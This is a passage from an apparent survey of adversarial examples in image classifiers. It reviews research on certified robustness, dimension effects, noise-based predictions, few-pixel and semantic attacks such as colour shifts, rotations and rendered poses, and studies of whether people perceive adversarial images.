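Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, took a step in that direction. They used a pretrained network to turn images into shorter codes and fine-tuned it so that the codes of each class formed roughly a bell-shaped cloud. Their classifier picks the cloud that best fits an image's code and calculates how far the image can move without changing the label. On CIFAR-10, it classified 90.14% of unaltered images correctly. It was correct with a calculated safe distance of at least 0.5 in L2 for 78.2% of images,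 and of at least 1.0 for 40.5%.

These figures suggest that the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a classifier to be considerably robust. The figures are weaker evidence than a verifier's proofs, though, because they depend on an estimate of how much the pretrained network can amplify a change near each image.

### The same images at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how localisation and robustness change with dimension. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and AI-generated images labelled by the program that made them (ResynthDB). They shrank each image to several sizes to change the number of pixel values while keeping the content the same.

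To measure how localised each class was, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller share of the space per dimension. As image size increased from 32-by-32 to 96-by-96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

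Some of this rise may be an artefact. A 96-by-96 colour image has 27,648 values, and most classes had only a few hundred original images, so the researchers used flips, rotations and similar edits to produce at least 30,000 per class. When there are barely more images than values per image, a fitted box tends to be too thin in some directions. But even a λ of 0.80 is far too large for Shafahi and colleagues' bound to be informative unless perturbations average about half of the full brightness range per value.

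The researchers then trained 192 networks on images between 64 and 400 pixels wide, using four designs, each with no defence or one of three defences. The table shows the perturbation size at which PGD succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images, for the most robust network at each image size. The figures are converted from mean squared error, and the change per value is a root-mean-square average in brightness levels.

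| Images | Change per value at 64 × 64 | Change per value at 400 × 400 | L2 length at 64 × 64 | L2 length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

At higher resolution, attacks became easier in the sense that each value had to change less, although the total L2 length of the change grew. The L2 length grew less than 6.25-fold, which is how much it would have grown if resolution made no difference to the change needed per value. The change per value shrank by less than the same factor, which is how much it would have shrunk if the same L2 length were enough at every size.

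This confirms that dimension matters in practice, but it weakens the theorem as an explanation. For classes with a bounded U, the theorem implies that the necessary change per value shrinks as images get larger. Real classes don't meet that condition, yet the change still shrinks, so something else must cause at least part of the effect.

Training may be one cause, since ordinary networks also became more vulnerable on the enlarged MNIST digits, where the best possible robustness provably hadn't changed. Network design may be another. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of geometry to random networks instead of the data. Other accounts focus on the features networks learn. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,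 also concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It suggests that robust classifiers may exist but be hard to find with current algorithms.

### Predicting adversarial distance from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network's adversarial examples are about as close to ordinary images as its errors on noisy images would lead us to expect. Anyone can observe those errors without an attack.

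Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a correctly classified image, and the network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, its distance from the image is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. For the photograph, a typical noisy copy is therefore almost 170 times as far away as the nearest error, in line with the square-root law.

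Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, as its errors were further from the test images than its performance in noise suggested.

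The formula fits well on average, but individual images can differ a lot, and each point in the comparison was the median of 50 images. When Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack found an image with a different wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024.

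Two-dimensional slices through the input space also showed errors from noise and attacks in the same connected area. In these slices, an adversarial example was the point in a large misclassified region closest to the original image, and noisy images occasionally fell deeper inside that region.

A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, this distance is again 0.23. To raise the median distance to 1 at the same σ, the error rate would have to be below one in 10²³. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, so using the same distance for the clean image still requires an assumption about the boundary's shape.

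Current training methods come nowhere near reducing errors in noise by that much. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on images with noise of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. In their experiments, training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, a better result than in the earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

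Because of this connection, researchers can also check a defence quickly by testing it in noise. Several published defences that had only made gradients unusable did no better in noise than an undefended network. However, a defence can fail this check and still work against small perturbations. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted them without improving in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its decision boundary not being close to flat.

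Their argument explains much of why adversarial examples are so close, but not why networks make errors on noisy inputs. The error rate and the distance to the boundary are two measurements of the same boundary, so neither has to cause the other.

### Changing about as many pixels as there are classes

Concentration of measure gives a weak result for attacks that change only a few pixels. For a 784-pixel image, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees a 99% chance of an error only if the attacker can change 65 pixels, even with U = 1. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Shamir, Safran and colleagues argued that changing about m pixels is enough to fool a network with m classes, and that the attacker can choose which wrong label the network gives.

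The argument uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each small piece of the input space. If only m pixels vary, where m is the number of classes, then within one piece a square matrix maps the pixel changes to changes in the class scores. This matrix is almost always invertible, so an attacker can work out which pixel changes would move the scores in any desired direction.

For example, suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog. Raising pixel A by 1 adds 2 to the cat score and 1 to the dog score, and raising pixel B by 1 adds 1 to both. To lower the cat score by 3 and raise the dog score by 3, the attacker must lower A by 6 and raise B by 9.

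In a real network, the table changes from one piece to the next, so the attack proceeds in steps. It takes a second image that the network labels as the target class and calculates how the scores would change along a straight line from the original image to the second one. It then reproduces those changes by adjusting only the chosen pixels, recalculating the table whenever it enters a new piece. One extra pixel helps it avoid getting stuck at the border between two pieces. The attack changes the same pixels at every step, so the L0 size of the perturbation stays at m + 1.

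Shamir and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network that was 95.72% accurate. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they made it label a 7 as each of the other nine digits. They found no such examples with 10 pixels.

The main weakness of this result is that it allows pixel values to be any real number. In the example above, the changes of −6 and +9 are impossible for values between 0 and 1. The result shows how easily a few input values can control a network's scores, but the altered input may not be an image. Shamir and colleagues suggest that an attacker could stay within the valid range by making smaller changes to more pixels, but they don't say how many more. Their argument also doesn't work for L2, where many small steps can add up to a large perturbation.

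They expected such examples to remain after adversarial training, since it changes neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linear structure. This is consistent with the gains from adversarial training against changes within fixed L2 and L∞ limits, because an attack that can change 11 pixels by any amount can far exceed those limits.

Shamir and colleagues also criticised the arguments from concentration of measure. Even if most points in the region that a network assigns to a class lie near its boundary, natural images might occupy only a small part of that region, far from the boundary. They added that the arguments don't show that an attacker can choose which wrong label the network gives. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since extended the theorem to chosen labels, assuming that every label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube as the dimension grows. The extension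 still needs a bounded U, so it has the same problem with localised classes. In their experiments, forcing a chosen label required on average about two to four times the mean squared error of an attack that accepts any wrong label.

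## From 2018: testing whether people see the true class

Attacks, verifiers and most of the theorems rely on the assumption that a slightly changed image still shows what the original showed, which only people can check. From 2018, researchers asked people to label adversarial images, sometimes after seeing them for less than a tenth of a second. They also looked for small changes that alter what an image shows, and for large changes that don't affect a network's output.

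### Why pixel norms are poor measures of likeness

Suppose a handwritten digit has a straight vertical stroke 20 pixels tall, pure white on black. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 black pixels white and 20 white pixels black. Hardly anyone would notice, but the change measures 40 in L0, about 6.3 in L2, and 1 in L∞, the maximum for L∞. The edit that turned a 3 into a 5 changed 20 pixels, so its L2 size was at most √20, or about 4.5. The shift is larger in both L0 and L2, even though it leaves the digit the same.

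No single budget suits both cases. A network that is robust only to changes of fewer than 20 pixels may mislabel the shifted digit, while one that is robust to every change of up to 40 pixels must label the 5 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues show that this dilemma arises with any distance that places an image closer to some image of another class than to one of its own class.

It also affects photographs. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels. They also cite an L∞ perturbation of 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, while random noise of that size is meaningless to people.

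### A crop two pixels smaller

A slight change to the edges of a photograph can also be large in pixel norm but nearly invisible. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested every square crop of several fixed sizes in 500 ImageNet photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five labels. Then they shrank each crop by two pixels, or shifted it by one, and checked whether the answer switched between correct and incorrect.

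At least one way of shrinking the crop by two pixels flipped ResNet's result for nearly 8% of crops with sides a fifth as long as the photograph's shorter side, and for nearly 2% of crops with sides four-fifths as long. These failures occurred in ordinary crops of ordinary photographs, without anyone searching for a perturbation.

To compare this with human vision, Srivastava and colleagues took 40 pairs of crops that differed by two pixels and showed the two versions to separate groups of 20 people. Each person chose from ten broad categories, such as dog or boat. People's success rates on the two versions differed by 14.5% on average, while the networks' confidence in the correct class differed by 56%.

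The difference in people's success rates may be partly chance, since two groups of 20 can easily differ by ten points even on identical images. The comparison also favours people, because the researchers had picked pairs on which a network failed. Still, people seem to be far less affected by these changes than networks are. However, earlier work had found very small crops that people can recognise but that become unrecognisable to them after a slight trim. In six photographs, such crops were less common for people than for networks, and they were in different places.

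### Digits that changed while the label stayed the same

Robust networks can fail in the opposite way. To make altered digits automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and found the nearest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. For the L0 version, they divided the difference between the two images into patches and copied only some of them onto the test digit.

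Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. For 55 of the 100 digits altered in L0, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new class. Careless labelling can't explain much of this result, because all the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The successful edits changed 26 pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave networks the digits that people had relabelled. The table shows how often three of the networks gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a published defence that had done well against ordinary attacks.

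| Network | L0 edits | L∞ edits of 0.3 | L∞ edits of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 in L∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. The adversarially trained network had a perturbation budget of 0.3 in L∞, so the middle column is its fairest test. It never gave the new label in that column.

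A mathematical guarantee did not ensure that a network's labels matched the judges' labels. A verification method had proved that one network would keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but the judges' label only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher had edited by hand, it gave the judges' label 12% of the time.

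Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, and none of them resemble the altered digits. A network can therefore rely on clues that happen to work in MNIST, such as the number of bright pixels. This is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but it is of very little use for handwriting in general. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

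### Very different images with the same confident label

A network can also ignore changes much larger than any usual budget. In 2019, Li, Zhang and Malik, in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, explained how this follows from the design of ReLU networks. If the input to a ReLU is −0.2, its output is 0, and the output stays 0 if the input falls to −5. Two images therefore produce the same output from a layer whenever

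- every ReLU with a positive input for the first image has exactly the same input for the second, and
- every other ReLU has an input of zero or less for both.

All later layers then produce the same results too, so the network gives both images the same label with the same confidence.

The set of images that meet these conditions can be very large. The MNIST network that Li and colleagues used takes 784 pixel values and has 256 ReLUs in its first layer. Even if the inputs to all 256 ReLUs must stay fixed, an image can change in at least 784 − 256 = 528 perpendicular directions without affecting the output, as long as the pixel values stay in range.

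Li and colleagues searched for images that approximately met the conditions. Starting from a different digit, they found five images that were clearly not 7s but had nearly the same first-layer output as a 7. They then mixed the five in random proportions to make 2,000 more images. The network labelled them all 7s, with a confidence of 1.0. In another search, on VGG16, they built images from patches of real photographs to make the differences easier to see. Starting from a photograph of a church, they found a set of images that the network labelled a cleaver. All 2,000 random mixtures of these images got the same label, with an average confidence of 0.80.

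The mixtures fill the space between the five images, so they form whole regions of misclassified inputs. But Li and colleagues judged for themselves what the images looked like and did not ask other people to label them.

### Distances learned from human choices

One response to the failure of pixel norms is to learn a better distance. A learned perceptual distance compares the activations that two images produce inside a trained network, typically with a formula such as

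d(x, x′) = Σ wₖ · (aₖ(x) − aₖ(x′))²,

where aₖ is the k-th activation and wₖ is its weight. To fit the weights, researchers show people an original image and two altered copies, and ask which copy looks more like the original. Training adjusts the weights until the copy that people chose usually has the smaller distance.

A distance of this kind can fit human choices well on the alterations used to train it and still fail on others, because it depends on a network with the weaknesses described above. Li and colleagues found images that look different but have nearly the same activations, so a distance based on those activations would be close to zero. The distance can also be too large. When Srivastava and colleagues compared crops one pixel apart, the activations looked the same in the first layers but clearly differed in the last ones, so a distance that relied on the last layers would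 exaggerate the change.

Neither study tested a learned distance, so they don't show how common such errors would be. But the formula has a slope with respect to every pixel, and an attacker can use that slope to search for errors, just as with a classifier.

### Seeing an adversarial photograph for 63 milliseconds

None of this shows what people see in the usual kind of adversarial photograph. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people under conditions designed to make mistakes likely. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast patterns to interrupt processing. The person then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

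Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer from neural networks to people. They made each perturbation against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of view. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness levels, a visible change and four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

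Each person saw several kinds of image:

- Some photographs were unaltered.
- Some had a perturbation towards the other class in the pair.
- Some had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, which leaves its size and texture almost unchanged but hardly affects networks.
- Some showed an object from neither class, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two.

People made more mistakes on the adversarial photographs than on those with upside-down perturbations. Most people did more than one pair, giving 91 comparisons, and accuracy was lower with the adversarial version in 61 of them. When neither answer was right, people chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance, so the perturbations didn't just make the photographs harder to see.

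The effect was small, however. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported that adversarial perturbations increased errors by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with upside-down perturbations. Their group sizes all match those of the 2018 experiment, so these are probably the same data rather than a replication.

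Elsayed and colleagues argued that they had fooled people instead of changing the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. This is mostly right, but when Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, the error rate was 13.5% for adversarial photographs and 8.9% for the control version. Some of the perturbations probably hid useful parts of the animal, which would explain part of the original effect.

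### Unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three experiments with no time limit and much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. In each experiment, nearly 400 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a particular class.

The most convincing of the three used pairs of copies of the same image, one perturbed towards one class and the other towards a second class. Someone might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette and have to say which looks more like a cat. In other blocks of trials, the question was about the second class. People tended to pick the copy perturbed towards the class they were asked about. If they had been picking the sharper or less distorted copy, they would have picked the same one both times.

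People chose the copy that the networks favoured only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They chose it about 56% of the time averaged over the four perturbation sizes, and 52% of the time when the perturbation size was two brightness levels. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations favoured the same copy 85.3% of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle patterns in images. The evidence for this is good, because the bias appeared in all three experiments and for every class. But the bias doesn't mean that people misread the photographs. They can slightly prefer one of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette while knowing that both show omelettes. When people had to classify single adversarial images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

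### Guessing what the network answered

A separate dispute concerns whether people can work out a network's wrong answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In most of them, people saw an image, learned that a machine had labelled it, and guessed the label. Many of the images were nonsense patterns that networks confidently label as objects, so they had no true class. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated views of objects with a misleading texture.

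Zhou and Firestone found that most people agreed with the network more often than chance and concluded that human and machine classification are "robustly related". Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same answers and found the agreement much weaker. The difference comes largely from what each team counted:

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
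|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Textured objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network on one image on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone who matched it on two or more as above chance. They also counted half of the people who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that by this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. No real participant agreed with it on even half of the images.

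They also ran new experiments with four labels per image. When the three labels besides the network's were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of the nonsense patterns. When the other labels also fitted the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", appeared with "lighter" and "table lamp" as other options. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 labels. People apparently used colour and shape to rule out bad options, which is much easier than recognising a volcano.

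Dujmović and colleagues have the better argument about how strong the agreement is. The altered digits are the closest of these images to ordinary adversarial examples, and people did only five points better than guessing on them, even though they were not allowed to give the digit's original label. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda. They suggested that the limits of eyesight might be the reason, but Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that networks also misclassify images because of features that people can see but ignore.

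### Human agreement at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

These experiments suggest that people nearly always see the true class in images made to fool ordinary networks. They see it less often when an attack targets a very robust network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team then labelled the other 2,629 images with and without the perturbation.

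On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. If they had labeled all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%.

The team also tried to identify images that no longer showed their original class. Four labellers, one of which was GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, classified the images. An image counted as valid if at least two labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the pictures often clearly showed an object of that class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

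The assumption that 8/255 is a safe budget for CIFAR-10 is therefore false for a noticeable minority of images. This doesn't undermine the results for ordinary networks, because an attack can fool them with much smaller changes that need not resemble anything. To fool a robust network, an attack apparently has to change features that also matter to people.

The exact percentages are less certain, because the sample was only three researchers, who knew what the study was about. Their 90.46% is generous because nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right. But it may also be too low, since CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and people mislabel some of them even without an attack.

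GPT-4 gave the original label to 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked images, well below the human average. The perturbations targeted a different network, so this tests transfer and doesn't show how GPT-4 would perform under an attack made against it. GPT-4 also didn't label the unaltered versions, so low resolution may have caused some of its errors. The result is old and is weak evidence about the vision-language models (which take both images and text) that people use in 2026.

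### Can more training reach the human level?

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million AI-generated images, and fitted formulas to the results. For training images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Making the network and the dataset larger shrinks the first two terms towards zero, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the remaining loss puts the limit at about 90%.

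That is close to the human estimate, and invalid images would explain why neither people nor networks can do better. The match is suggestive, but it could partly be luck, because one number comes from three people and the other is extrapolated far beyond any network the team trained. The team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The formulas also describe only one family of network designs and one training method, so a better method could change the forecast.

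The team beat an earlier record by about one percentage point with the same amount of training computation, using more training images and a network with less than a third as many parameters.

Progress since then has been slow. When Bunzel surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, its newest network dated from 2024. The networks with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack all used a method called MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training:

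| Dataset and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

RobustBench still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10 in L∞, despite its lower score of 73.71%, presumably because attacks outside the standard set found more errors in the MeanSparse network. Both scores are about 15 points or more below the human estimate.

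The gap between people and the network remains after the invalid images are removed. On the remaining 9,273 images, Bartoldson and colleagues' network reaches 79.49% accuracy and the human average rises to 96.46%. So even after allowing for images that really did change class, the network mislabels about one in five images, and people can recognise most of those.

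## From 2018: searching through natural changes

Rotating a photograph by ten degrees changes many pixel values by far more than the usual limits allow, but people still see the same object, as they do after a change of colour, lighting or camera position. Around 2018, researchers began searching for misclassifications among changes like these instead of among small changes to individual pixels.

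This made the search space much smaller. An attacker has to choose 3,072 values to perturb a CIFAR-10 image, but only an angle to rotate it. All the rotated copies of an image form a curve in the input space, and allowing horizontal and vertical shifts as well extends the curve into a three-dimensional sheet. A search over the sheet finds only the places where an adversarial region crosses it, but the sheet has so few dimensions that a program can test points all over it and map the results.

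### Changing the colours

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount and the saturation by another amount. It leaves the value unchanged, so the object keeps its outline and most of its shading.

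Such a change can be very large in pixel norm. Rotating the hue a third of the way round the wheel turns a red pixel with levels of 200, 50 and 50 into a green one with levels of 50, 200 and 50. Two of the levels change by 150, almost 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

The attack tries up to 1,000 random shifts and stops at the first misclassification. It allows any hue from the start but widens the range of saturation shifts gradually, because large ones make an image grey or garish. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

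| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the colour search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained on pixel perturbations | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first random hue fooled the ordinary VGG16 on more than 14% of the images. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection. Training on colour-shifted images helped a lot, though Hosseini and Poovendran expected that network to remain vulnerable to other natural changes.

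They justified the attack with evidence that people name objects by shape more than by colour, but they didn't ask anyone to label the altered images. Assuming that a colour change leaves the correct label unchanged seems fine for CIFAR-10, whose classes are all animals and vehicles, since a purple frog is still a frog. The same assumption would be wrong for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

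### Grids over rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their size. The limit on rotation matters for digits, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. They tested 31 angles and five shifts in each of two directions, for a total of 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image. They counted an image as correct only if the network labelled all 775 versions correctly.

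They compared this grid with one random change, with the worst of ten random changes, and with a gradient attack that adjusted the angle and the shifts over 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy of conventionally trained networks:

| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient attack | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
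| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a gradient attack with 200 steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random change. Trying ten random changes worked better than the gradient attack on all three datasets.

Rotations and shifts together lowered accuracy much more than either did alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.17% with a grid of shifts alone and 24.71% with rotations alone. Rotating an image cuts off its corners, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture. Accuracy under the combined grid was still only 6.55%, so missing corners can't be the main cause of the errors.

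A grid search can miss failures between the grid's points, so it can't prove that an image is safe. This grid seems fine enough in practice. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tried a finer grid of 7,500 changes on some of its networks and found only slightly lower accuracy.

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations didn't help here either, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy under the grid to 1.20%. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid to 58.90%, but on ImageNet it gained less than two points. Engstrom and colleagues did better by trying ten random changes to each training image and training on the one the network did worst on. When they also took a vote among the network's predictions for several random versions of each test image, accuracy reached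 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

### Why gradient attacks do badly here

Gradient attacks on pixels work well partly because the many peaks in the loss around an image are almost equally high, as Mądry and colleagues found. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they instead saw many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas with no slope to follow. With only three settings to adjust, a gradient attack has few ways around a low peak. A grid search isn't affected by the shape of the loss, and with three settings it needs little enough computation to be practical.

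The rotation angles that fool a network often fall in separate ranges. A network might misclassify a photograph rotated by 5 degrees, classify it correctly at 10 and misclassify it again at 20. Networks misclassified most images at only a small share of the grid points, but they misclassified a significant fraction of images at 20% or more of the points.

This is weak evidence for isolated pockets. Two separate stretches on the curve of rotated images may belong to one adversarial region, connected through other directions in the input space, and a search that only rotates the image can't show whether they do.

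### Posing objects in a rendered scene

A renderer is a program that computes an image from a description of a scene, including its objects, lights and camera. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used one to test Inception v3 on 30 detailed 3D models, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. Six numbers set an object's pose, three for its position and three for its rotation.

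The network correctly classified 83.23% of the images that showed each object in 36 views common in ImageNet, so it could classify rendered images. Alcorn and colleagues then drew poses at random from the whole range of rotations and positions in front of the camera. For the median object, the network classified only 3.09% of these images correctly.

Correct classifications were concentrated at a few rotations and at positions close to the camera, while confident errors occurred almost evenly across all poses. The network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. This suggests that unfamiliar rotations cause many of the errors.

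Alcorn and colleagues also started from correctly classified poses and varied one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees for tipping an object forwards or backwards, 9 for rolling it sideways and 10 for turning it around. Moving it two pixels sideways could be enough. But they picked the starting poses at random from all the correct ones, so some were probably near a decision boundary, and a more standard pose, such as a side view of a bus, may be less fragile.

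Lighting seemed to matter less. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes. However, accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall further, so we can infer little from this about how lighting affects ordinary views.

The 3.09% also doesn't fairly measure how much of the pose space is adversarial, because some random poses show a distant speck or the underside of a vehicle, and nobody asked people to label them. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. But in many of the failures the object was easy to recognise, such as a school bus on its side, and the researchers reproduced several misclassified poses that they had found in real photographs.

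AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 confidently misclassified. This is weak evidence that failures transfer between networks, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. Retraining AlexNet on the failures reduced its error on the same objects to 6.7%. Its error on other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%, so it had mostly learned the particular objects it was retrained on.

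Gradients were more useful in this experiment than in the rotation tests. Alcorn and colleagues estimated the gradient by moving each setting slightly in both directions and comparing the losses of the two images. Starting from the best of 300 random poses, this method reached a chosen wrong label 92% of the time, compared with 78% for random search. Gradients can apparently improve a promising pose even when they are poor at finding one.

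### Mapping camera angles

In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) drew full maps by varying the camera's direction around an object and its height above or below the object. They rendered a view every three degrees, or about 4,000 views per object. With 100 objects and four networks, this took 1.6 million classifications.

On some maps, a patch of misclassified views lay in the middle of a large area that the network labelled correctly and confidently. Hamdi and Ghanem call these patches "semantic traps", because tests of a few surrounding views would suggest that the network also classifies the views between them correctly. Inception v3 had the clearest patches. Some patches appeared in the maps of several networks, which suggests that ImageNet contains few photographs from those angles.

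### Growing a box from one point

A full map quickly becomes impossible as the number of settings grows. With 180 values for each of eight settings, it would need 180⁸ images, or about 10¹⁸. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start with a tiny box around one point and expand it.

Suppose a network fails to recognise a teapot viewed from 120 degrees, and the box initially covers 119 to 121 degrees. The method compares the network's scores at the edges of the box with its scores slightly further out. It moves an edge outwards if the network also misclassifies the teapot just beyond it, and stops once the network classifies the teapot correctly there. If the network fails between 100 and 140 degrees, the box should end up covering roughly that range.

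More precisely, let g be one minus the network's score for the correct class, so that g is high where the network fails. The method adjusts the edges to minimise

(total of g in a thin strip around the box) − (total of g inside the box).

In their experiments, Hamdi and Ghanem replaced g with the score itself, so the same procedure found a box of correct classifications.

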